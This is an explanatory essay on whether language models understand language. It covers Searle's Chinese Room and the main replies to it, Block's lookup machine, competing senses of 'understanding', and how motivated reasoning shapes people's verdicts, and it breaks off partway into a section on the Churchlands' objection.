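# Whether language models understand, and how wishes shape the answer

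## Background: strong AI, language models and motivated reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. Such models hold long conversations, write working software and pass professional exams. People disagree about whether the models understand any of the language they produce.

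That disagreement contains two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a language model understands, and the second is why people answer as they do, often with great confidence. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone may badly want machines to understand, or badly want them not to, and be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the wish.

The best-known argument that no computer understands merely by running a program is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the argument is unsound and that many people are sure of its conclusion partly because they want it to be true. Searle had made a similar remark about his opponents. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he wrote that he could hardly imagine how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could find one of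 the main replies plausible.

Searle taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1959. He first became known for his work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising and ordering. Daily Nous' *John Searle (1932-2025)* lists *Speech Acts* (1969) and *Intentionality* (1983) among his books. He died on 17 September 2025, aged 93. Dennett wrote on consciousness, evolution and religion. According to The Tufts Daily's *Daniel Dennett, Tufts professor emeritus and renowned philosopher, passes away at 82* (2024), he taught at Tufts University from 1971 until the end of 2022 and died on 19 April 2024. Both men thought that physical processes in the brain produce the mind, but they disagreed about whether running the right program would be enough to produce one.

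### What Searle was attacking

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, under which we should count a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human in typed conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs, using a database of background information, already understood English sentences. John Searle took his example of such a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories.

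In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people readily answer no, even though the answer isn't in the story. In a second version, he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people answer yes. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained a "script", a stored representation of what people ordinarily know about restaurants.

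Searle objected to a claim about the programs, not to the programs themselves. The claim, which he named strong AI, is that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands. Applied to Schank's work, it meant that the machine really understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for example because writing a program requires a psychologist to state a hypothesis precisely. Searle accepted weak AI, at least for the purposes of his paper.

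Some founders of AI did hold the strong view. Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as claiming in 1963 that computers can have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings, and he quoted John McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle added that Schank, the author of his main example, might not hold the view himself.

Strong AI and the Turing test are easy to confuse. Strong AI is the thesis that a machine's program is what makes it understand, while the Turing test is a rule about when the evidence justifies crediting a machine with intelligence, and does not cover what goes on inside it. Searle's story bears on both because it describes something that passes the test by running a program.

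### The Chinese Room

The idea of a person doing a computer's work by hand is older than Searle's paper. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in English for a person to follow. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the page are chess moves. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

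Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions, though he doesn't know this. They also give him rules in English, which they call a program, for matching symbols across the batches by shape alone and choosing which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. They call the symbols he returns answers. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside could tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and from outside his answers to those look equally good. Searle says he would understand the English but not a word of the Chinese. He concludes that a computer running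 the same program would not understand Chinese either, since it has nothing he lacks.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the paper with 27 commentaries and Searle's replies to them, and the debate has continued since. By 1991, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing research project of refuting Searle. The 1980 thought experiment is about understanding Chinese, but the popular version has changed a little. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) describes the room as an argument that AI could never be conscious. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the original argument does not directly support this change.

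### How a current language model works

Current language models produce answers very differently from Schank's programs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes their standard design, the Transformer, which dates from 2017.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each fragment with its number in a fixed list, here 359, 71 and 66291. The model then converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers learned for that token during training. Keller and Eisenmann suggest thinking of the vector as encoding the token's potential meanings.

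The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms every vector separately. Take the word "bat". Its vector may start out with features related both to animals and to sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

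$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

Nearly all the work in the layers is matrix multiplication, and the numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. They start out random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them. The program feeds the model a stretch of real text and checks the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It scores the error as $-\log p$, which is about 0.7 if the model gave that token one chance in two and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process on more text, an enormous amount of it from the internet. Researchers did not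 expect models trained only to predict the next token to solve such a vast range of other tasks.

Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They also have people rate its outputs, and adjust the weights so that it produces the preferred kind more often. For "reasoning" models, they add training on problems, typically ones whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The model comes to write a long sequence of intermediate tokens before answering, which improves results on various tasks that involve logic.

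Many of the strongest models take in images, audio or video as well as text. Software converts these inputs into tokens of the same general sort as text tokens. Many models can also use tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A deployed system can therefore receive information from outside its training data, and its outputs can change things in the world.

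Language models differ from Schank's program in a way that matters a great deal for the dispute about understanding. Schank's team wrote the restaurant script, so anyone could open the program and read what it contained about restaurants. The developers of a language model write its design and training procedure, but training sets its billions of weights automatically. Although the developers know every arithmetical operation the model performs, they cannot tell by reading the weights what a given one is for, or what procedure leads the model to a given answer. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

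The difference does not by itself exempt language models from the Chinese Room argument. Searle wrote that nothing in his argument depended on the details of Schank's programs, and that it applied to any computer simulation of mental phenomena. A trained language model still runs a formal procedure, which a person could in principle carry out very slowly with pencil and paper. But one of Searle's supporting remarks needs rewording. He held that the information in the Chinese symbols was "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". No programmer wrote anything about restaurants into a language model, so if the weights hold such information, it got there some other way.

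### What motivated reasoning is

Dennett's remark about what people want to be true bears on an old dispute in psychology. Early researchers assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics pointed out that every experiment on the subject could be explained without motives. People might have drawn flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the evidence and concluded that motives do affect reasoning, within limits.

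The psychologist Ziva Kunda defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that psychologists now mostly use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate.

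Wishes can bias reasoning only so far, because people also want to feel that they are being reasonable. Kunda argues that people search their memory for support for the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. In one experiment she describes, she and two colleagues selected introverts and extraverts and led some of each to believe that extraversion is good for a person, and others that introversion is. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait. But what people knew about themselves limited this effect, and the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised.

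Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person has persuaded himself that the conclusion is true. A company spokesman who thinks his firm's chatbot understands him but denies it in public is lying. According to Kunda, a motivated reasoner does not notice that he has consulted only part of what he knows, or that he might have justified the opposite conclusion if his wishes had been different.

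Motivated reasoning is harder to distinguish from ordinary error. People make plenty of mistakes without wanting a particular conclusion, and *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats such cognitive fallacies as a separate class because they can occur with no motive at all. For instance, people testing a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they would like it to be true. In principle, the two can be told apart by changing the wish and holding everything else fixed. If the conclusion changes, the wish was part of the cause.

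People's wishes and earlier beliefs tend to coincide, and either can produce the same verdict. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect robust, since researchers have replicated it many times with different materials and designs, but they regard this confounding as a central unsolved problem. They describe an attempt to address it by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some participants knew the study's results and others did not. Both belief and desire biased the ratings. Even this design doesn't fully separate the two, since people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works.

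The same problem arises in explaining people's opinions about machines. A person may have spent thirty years with software that plainly understood nothing, and may also hate the idea that a computer could understand as she does. Her experience and her distaste both lead her to answer that language models do not understand, so an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which of them produced it.

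## What it means to understand

The woman who has spent thirty years with software and says that language models do not understand could mean that they misuse words, that nothing inside them stands for what the words name, that they never grasp why anything is so, or that they have no experience of understanding. One of these could be true of a system without the others, so nobody can check her claim for accuracy or bias until she says which she means. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that it seems presumptuous to ask what the models understand while ignoring centuries of philosophical work on understanding.

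### Four senses

Competent use of a word means using it and responding to it correctly in new cases. Someone who understands "borrow" in this sense knows that if Ana borrows Ben's bicycle, Ana has it and Ben still owns it, and can work out what happens if Ana lends it to Carl. Success on new cases is evidence of competent use, but changing only the names in an old case does not make it new. If a system answers correctly about Ana and Ben but fails when the same question is worded in an unfamiliar way, it has probably learned something about the wording. A pattern of failures that depends on wording rather than meaning is much stronger evidence of this than a single failure, because people who know a word well also make mistakes.

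The Turing test tests language use. According to Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, language use is a sign of understanding language, which in turn is a sign of thinking. The inference from use to understanding needs an argument unless "understanding" means competent use, in which case using language well enough is understanding it.

Representation is having internal states that stand for what words refer to. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect several conditions for it, using the Golden Gate Bridge as their example. A state that stands for the bridge should become active whenever the bridge comes up, however it is described and in any language the system handles. It should reach full strength only for that bridge, since otherwise it might stand for bridges or famous landmarks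 in general. The system must also use the state to produce its answers about the bridge. Finally, it must be possible for the state to be wrong, so if it becomes active for the Brooklyn Bridge, that counts as a mistake.

An observer can sometimes decode a fact from a system's activity even though the system doesn't represent it, so decoding alone is limited evidence of representation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a climate model that has no variable for jet streams, although a classifier with the right background knowledge could recover them from the model's numbers. Hardly anyone would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Researchers get better evidence by changing the state and checking whether the system's answers about the bridge change as they predicted. If they scramble the state and the answers stay the same, the state was not producing them. Searle holds that no program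 can give a system representation in this sense, whatever an intervention shows.

Explanatory grasp is seeing why something is so by connecting many facts through a few principles. A child may know that ice floats on water and that steel sinks. Someone who grasps that a solid object floats when it is less dense than the liquid can also predict that steel will float on mercury, without having seen or heard of it. We can therefore test for explanatory grasp by asking "what if" questions whose answers nobody has supplied. If two questions depend on the same principle and a system gets only one right, it probably isn't relying on that principle.

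A system can represent something while having little grasp of what explains it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that an agent understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep neural networks often meet this standard. They generally fall short of the scientific ideal, though, partly because their internal models unify the facts only weakly.

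Felt understanding is the experience a person has when a sentence makes sense to her. She learns more from a radio station in her own language than from one in a foreign language, but listening to it also feels different. We usually infer that other people have such experiences from what they report and from their similarity to us. A language model's reports are much weaker evidence, because its training text is full of people describing their experiences and it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any. There is also no accepted test that would show that a model lacks the experience. Philosophers disagree about whether a system could understand in the other senses without it.

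### A calculator, a toddler, a dog and a student

A pocket calculator adds 7,316 and 4,928 correctly without having stored that sum, so it handles new cases perfectly within a tiny domain. Its internal states play the role of numbers, and changing one changes the answer predictably. Yet most people would say that it understands nothing, even though it makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic than they do. They may think it is too narrow, since it can't use 12,244 to work out whether a crowd will fit into a stadium. They may also think that its states stand for numbers only because engineers decided they should, or that it doesn't experience anything.

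A toddler calls the family dog "dog" but also says "dog" when she sees a cow. Her use of the word is worse than the calculator's use of numerals, and she can't explain anything about dogs. But when she hears the word and the dog is out of sight, she goes looking for it. Most people readily say that she understands the word, at least a little, and take it for granted that she has experiences. They are probably also influenced by what she will be able to do next year, although that isn't evidence about what she understands now.

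*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that people have asked whether animals and infants understand, not only machines. A dog that sits when its owner says "sit" may have learned the word, the tone of voice, or a hand movement that always comes with it. The owner can test this by saying the word flatly from behind a door. A dog that passes may still have learned only that a certain sound calls for a certain action. A dog that hears "ball" and fetches the ball from the next room, ignoring the other toys, gives better evidence of an internal state that stands for a ball.

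The student who recites a definition but cannot apply it has the opposite problem. He can repeat his textbook's statement that inflation is the rate at which prices rise. But when asked what happened to prices when inflation fell from 8% to 3%, he says that they fell, when in fact they kept rising, only more slowly. He lacks competent use of the word outside the textbook sentence, and he lacks explanatory grasp. He may still feel sure that he understands inflation, so the feeling of understanding is poor evidence of these abilities.

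### Block's lookup machine

In all of these cases, behaviour gives the observer some evidence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block considered whether two systems could behave in exactly the same intelligent way, whatever anyone said to them, even though only one of them was intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that holds a typed conversation for a fixed time, say an hour. A person can type only finitely many things in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Imagine that programmers have written, in advance, a reply to every sensible remark the person could make at each point in each of these conversations. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it is not intelligent, because it only searches a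 list, and the people who wrote the replies did any thinking the replies reflect. He calls his general position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it.

People already judge ordinary actions in this way. Block remarks in a later essay that a series of movements might be a throw if it had one mental cause, and a dance to get the ants off if it had another. The lookup machine extends the point to conversation. It looks faultless for an hour by the standard of competent use, but it has no state that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. If someone alters the stored line about the bridge's colour in one conversation, the machine will still give the old answer in all the others. It also has no explanatory grasp, because it stores each case separately, with no principle connecting them. Anyone who agrees that the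 machine lacks something must accept that understanding requires more than competent use, judged from outside.

Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's, which is that no program is enough for understanding. Block's lookup machine shows only that one way of producing good answers doesn't amount to intelligence, and leaves open whether other programs could be intelligent.

The machine is also impossibly large. Suppose that at each turn there are only $b$ sensible things for the person to say, and that the conversation has $n$ turns. The machine then needs this many stored replies:

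$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^n$$

With 1,000 possible remarks and 30 turns, that comes to a little over $10^{90}$. The observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms.

Block's point requires only a coherent description of the machine, so the machine's size doesn't refute it. But the size limits what we can learn from the example about machines that exist. A system that converses well for an hour and fits in a building cannot have stored every conversation, so it must exploit regularities in language or in the world. Good answers to new questions are therefore evidence against pure lookup, although they don't show what the system is doing instead, which might still be fairly shallow. The size should also make people less confident in their intuitions about the machine. Those who find it obviously mindless are probably picturing a large filing cabinet, but the machine would be bigger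 than the universe, and nobody has experience judging objects of that size.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, the most sceptical view is that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. To assess that view, we have to say what a system would need inside it, beyond a list, to understand.

### Two attempts at a definition

Beckmann and Queloz begin from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers by what gets connected. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, so that a nickname for the bridge, a French sentence about it and a photograph of it all activate the same internal representation. State-of-the-world understanding connects such representations to match the facts, for example by linking the bridge with San Francisco or Marie Curie with physics. Some of these connections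 stay fixed, while others need constant updating, as when a player tracks the pieces in a board game.

Principled understanding connects facts to one another through the rule behind them. Beckmann and Queloz use the example of addition on a loop, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. On a loop of 113 numbers there are 12,769 such sums. A system could memorise them all or find one procedure that produces every answer.

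The lower two tiers are kinds of representation, and principled understanding is close to explanatory grasp. Felt understanding plays no part in the account. The account is graded, since a system can reach one tier and not the next, and can reach different tiers on different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism inside a model handles a given task, rather than which tier language models as a class belong to. They also distinguish crystallized understanding, which rests on a principle learned in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. Drawing on research into how models work internally, they conclude that language models can reach all three tiers but mix this understanding with memorisation and crude shortcuts.

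The pocket calculator is a problem for the top tier. Beckmann and Queloz find the hallmarks of principled understanding in a tiny network trained only on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, because it went from memorised answers to a general procedure. A calculator also has a general procedure and stores no table of answers. If the network understands addition, it is hard to see why the calculator doesn't. The network learned its procedure in training, whereas engineers built the calculator's. But if that difference mattered, two circuits that work identically could differ in understanding because of their histories, and on this account understanding was supposed to depend on how a system works. It might be better to require the lower tiers as well, since neither device connects its numbers with anything that people count. That would save the definition, but the network, its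 neatest example, would no longer qualify.

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the American journalist Robert Wright sets felt understanding aside because we have no way of knowing whether machines have it. He first defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. More precisely, he says, a system understands if it uses information-processing structures "functionally comparable" to those critical to understanding in the human brain. His definition is graded too, because a system can have some of these structures and lack others. Wright thinks that language models have key elements of understanding but not all of them, and he uses this conclusion against Searle.

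Applying Wright's definition requires knowing which structures in the brain are critical to understanding and which structures a language model uses. Wright concedes that there is a lot we don't know about either. This is a more serious problem than he allows, because whether two structures are comparable depends on how closely one looks. A brain and a language model are alike if we describe both as relating words to one another and using the result to choose the next word, but nothing alike if we describe one as cells firing and the other as matrices multiplying. Without a theory of what the brain's structures contribute, people can choose the level of description that gives the answer they expected. Rapaport considers the same kind of model and finds it not at all clear that its processes closely parallel human ones. Wright's definition would also rule out a creature that explained physics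 brilliantly by some route unlike ours, which seems wrong.

### Why a yes-or-no question divides people

Suppose two people agree on every answer a language model gives and on what every part of it does, but one says that it understands English and the other says that it doesn't. If the first means that it uses English competently and the second means that it has no feeling of understanding, more experiments on its answers won't settle the disagreement, because both people already expect the same results.

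Wright and Rapaport both accept that language models work with relations among words. Wright calls the model's map of these relations a kind of semantics. Rapaport uses "semantics" only for relations between a system and the world outside it, and counts all relations among a system's own symbols as syntax. This is a difference in how they use the word "semantics". The substantive question between them is whether relations among words could ever be enough to give the words meaning.

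People can also talk past each other because they have in mind different systems, or different things for a system to understand. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and recommends specifying the relation, the system and the target. The system needs specifying because a language model is often part of a larger one. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes its prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of what has happened. A model that gets long multiplications wrong may get them right once its harness includes a calculator, so anyone who asks whether "it" understands multiplication has to say whether "it" includes the calculator.

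Even people who agree on the sense, the system and the target may disagree about how much is enough. The toddler uses "dog" correctly most of the time, but no set number of correct uses marks when she begins to understand it. Keller and Eisenmann criticise researchers who treat cognitive abilities as all-or-nothing and infer from a model's failure on some task that it lacks the ability altogether. Such abilities vary a good deal among people too. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt has an account of understanding that doesn't depend on subjective awareness. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he and his colleagues have begun working on whether one benchmark could measure degrees of understanding in both humans and machines. Debating such a score would be better than debating yes or no, but people would still have to agree that it measured the right thing.

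People keep arguing over the word "understand" because it affects what they do. For example, they rely more on an adviser who understands their problem than on one who has memorised some good answers. The word also has several senses and no agreed threshold, which suits anyone who wants a particular verdict. Kunda argued that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a respectable case for it. That is easy with "understand", since a person can choose a demanding sense for machines and a lenient one for toddlers, or the reverse, without saying anything false. It is harder if each side has to say beforehand which sense it means and how it will test for it.

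| Sense | Test | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Competent use | Correct use of words in new cases and new wordings | Whether the cases were really new |
| Representation | An internal state that tracks the thing, helps produce the answers, and can be wrong | Whether the state refers to the thing or merely varies with it |
| Explanatory grasp | Correct and consistent answers to "what if" questions | Whether the system uses a principle or many separate shortcuts |
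| Felt understanding | No agreed test; people rely on reports and on likeness to themselves | Whether a machine could have it, and whether the other senses depend on it |

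## From the man in the room to the whole system

Searle knew that understanding has degrees and kinds, but he thought he could ignore them because his argument needed only clear cases. He understood stories in English well, in French less well, in German even less, and in Chinese not at all. He held that a computer has no understanding at all, rather than partial understanding like his of German. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how he generalizes from one man who knows no Chinese to every computer.

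### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises the core of the argument as a reductio, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

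Write $R(x,C)$ for "$x$ runs program $C$" and $U(x)$ for "$x$ understands Chinese". Strong AI then requires that

$$\exists C\,\forall x\,\bigl(R(x,C)\rightarrow U(x)\bigr)$$

Searle offers himself as an $x$ that runs $C$ and does not understand. One exception refutes a claim about every $x$, but he needs an exception for each candidate program, so he insists that he can be given any program you like. The exception can be imaginary. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), he explained that strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program must think, not just that it might, because running that program is all there is to thinking. A possible case of running the program without understanding would refute that view.

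The argument is vulnerable because the formula requires the $x$ that runs the program to be the same $x$ that fails to understand. If the program is run by a system made up of Searle, his rulebook, scratch paper and boxes of symbols, then his ignorance of Chinese is a fact about only one part of that system.

The conclusion is also narrower than people often assume, because it leaves open that a computer might understand because of something other than its program. Searle noted that his own computers gave off heat and a hum, and asked whether they might give off consciousness as well. He thought the idea scientifically hopeless, but said the Chinese Room was not supposed to refute it.

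Almost everyone grants that the man does not understand. One exception is the philosopher Larry Hauser, who objects that Searle only seems to himself to understand nothing, and people can be wrong about their own minds. But the man lacks more than awareness, since he can't point to the symbol for "hamburger" when someone asks him in English. The philosopher Jerry Fodor eventually denied that the man runs the program at all, because in a real computer each symbol directly causes the next step, with nobody in between to read a rulebook. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of all. A believer in strong AI who accepts it must give up the idea that anything able to carry out a program's steps can run the program.

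Most critics therefore accept that the man carries out the program and understands nothing, but deny that this tells us anything about the computer. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, describes a "virtual consensus" among them that the man's mental properties are irrelevant, and argues against it. The critics reached that consensus mainly through the systems reply.

### The systems reply

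The man in the room does the job of a computer's central processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand anything by itself. According to the systems reply, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, which includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the paper on which the man writes his intermediate results. People who give this reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that this means nothing in the room does.

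Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, so the system wouldn't understand Chinese either.

This answers the objection that Searle argued from a part to the whole, but now he argues from the whole to a part. He reasons that the man does not understand and the system is part of the man, so the system does not understand. That inference is also invalid. A man does not weigh 300 grams, although his heart may. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a mental example, in which modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball, even though most people who can catch have no idea how to solve such equations. Perhaps, then, the memorised system could understand Chinese even if the man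 doesn't.

Searle anticipated this. He said that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But that describes what the man notices when he runs the program, and the dispute is about whether the Chinese part knows anything more.

His better answer was to ask why anyone should believe this second understander exists. The only reason he could find was that it passes the Turing test, and he had designed the example to discredit that test. He added that if a program with the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, because at some level of description it processes information.

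Searle is right that "it answers well, so it understands" will not persuade anyone who doubts the test. His comparison with the stomach is weaker. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) with a commentary. They remark that with a code invented after the fact, you could find a Chopin concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink. But they say you will not find a system of representations in a liver or a car engine that keeps itself up to date under one fixed code. The Chinese program differs from a stomach in at least one relevant way, because a single dictionary can interpret everything that goes in and comes out.

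The systems reply blocks Searle's inference from the man to the whole system, but it doesn't show that the system understands. To rule out that it does, Searle needs an independent reason to think that handling symbols can never produce understanding. In 1990 he argued that shuffling symbols gives the whole room no more access to their meanings than it gives the man. This is the central premise of his argument about syntax and semantics. The story of the man was supposed to support that premise, so using the premise to defend the story is circular.

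### Two speakers in one room

Searle thought it absurd to say that a man, a book and a pile of paper jointly understand Chinese, and some people who like the systems reply are uneasy about saying it too. As early as 1980, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and others suggested that running a program might instead create an understander distinct from both the man and the apparatus. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. A video game creates characters in roughly this way, and if a character speaks only Chinese, nobody would infer that the console speaks only Chinese. The question is then whether running the program creates any understanding, not whether the thing that runs it comes to understand.

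The philosopher David Cole developed this reply by considering what the room would be asked. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what somebody did in a restaurant. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle would write the answers in Chinese, but they would not describe his own height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not influence them.

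Cole then imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages might express quite different memories and beliefs, and each set might include a denial of knowing the other language. If there are minds behind these answers, there must be two, since one mind can't both know Korean and not know it. Two different minds can't both be identical with Searle, or with the whole system. Neither has a better claim than the other, so Cole concludes that neither is Searle or the system.

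Cole's example is good evidence that any understanding in the room isn't the man's, but it doesn't show that there is any. A bilingual novelist could write the same two sets of answers for two characters who don't understand each other's language, and only one mind would be at work. Unlike Searle, though, the novelist would understand the answers she wrote. This difference helps Cole, because if producing those answers takes understanding, it has to come from somewhere other than the man, and the programmers are the only other people involved.

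The physicist Roger Penrose imagines the calculation spread over the population of India, and finds it very hard to believe that some disembodied understanding would arise from the people's work without any of them being aware of it. Cole had earlier imagined a case that suggests the opposite, in which each of his neurons is conscious and knows that it is squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they produce somebody who understands English, even though they do.

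The distinction between a program and the characters it produces is useful for language models, because the same weights can produce a patient tutor for one user and a rude pirate for another, with different opinions and claimed memories. Someone who asks whether "the model" understands should say whether she means the weights, the running software or the character she is talking to.

### Water pipes and replaced neurons

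Suppose a program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it, rather than using stored facts as Schank's does. People who give the brain simulator reply think that running this program would produce understanding. They can agree with Searle that running Schank's program would not, but they reject his claim that the same is true of every program.

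Searle first remarked that this was an odd reply for believers in strong AI to make. Their view was attractive because it let psychologists study the mind as a program without knowing how the brain worked. Searle then changed the story so that the man operates a huge arrangement of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

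The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Searle's evidence has changed here. In the original story he could report on his own understanding, but nobody can report from inside the pipes, so he has to rely on the feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had a similar feeling about machines in general. He imagined walking through a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged human brain would find the same sort of thing, and brains do understand. So if a mechanism looks mindless from inside, that is very weak evidence that it is mindless.

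The rainstorm comparison doesn't settle much either, because although a simulated storm gets nothing wet, a simulated calculator produces real sums. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and each can supply plenty of examples.

A harder case for Searle comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Surgeons replace the cells of your brain one at a time with chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. You would go on talking just as you do now, but Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, you would at some stage stop meaning anything by it. In a later version, the patient is called Otto, and Searle sits in the Chinese Room and controls each artificial neuron by radio without knowing what the switches do. If Otto noticed a change, he couldn't mention it, because by hypothesis his speech is the same as before.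 Searle must hold either that Otto's understanding fades gradually while his speech stays the same or that it vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced. Neither is contradictory, so the case doesn't refute him, but both are hard to believe, which was largely his reason for rejecting the systems reply.

The philosopher John Haugeland put another variation to Searle. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, but a tiny, extremely fast demon in her head stimulates each neuron at exactly the moment when a signal should have arrived. Searle said that she still understands what she says, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and merely need some help. Nobody supposes that the demon follows her conversation, so in this case Searle did not treat the operator's ignorance as a sign that nobody understands.

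Hofstadter and Dennett compare the two stories. They treat such thought experiments as settings on a machine with five knobs, and add their own setting, in which the woman's brain is as big as the Earth.

| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon | The enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| What the process copies | Concepts and ideas | Nerve firings | Nerve firings |
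| Size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Operator | A man | A tiny demon | A demon the size of a man |
| Speed | One step every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with the brain | A human working pace |

The enlarged brain differs from Haugeland's case only in size and speed, but the demon now looks much like a man slowly following instructions in an enormous room. Hofstadter and Dennett think that anyone who listened to the woman before should keep listening to her. Searle can still say that both of her brains contain neurons and his room does not. That position is consistent, but his argument then rests entirely on the neurons, not on the man's ignorance of Chinese, which was what made the story convincing.

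### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but objected to his reasons. They also expected conventional AI to fail, because its programs were so slow at things brains do quickly, such as recognising objects.

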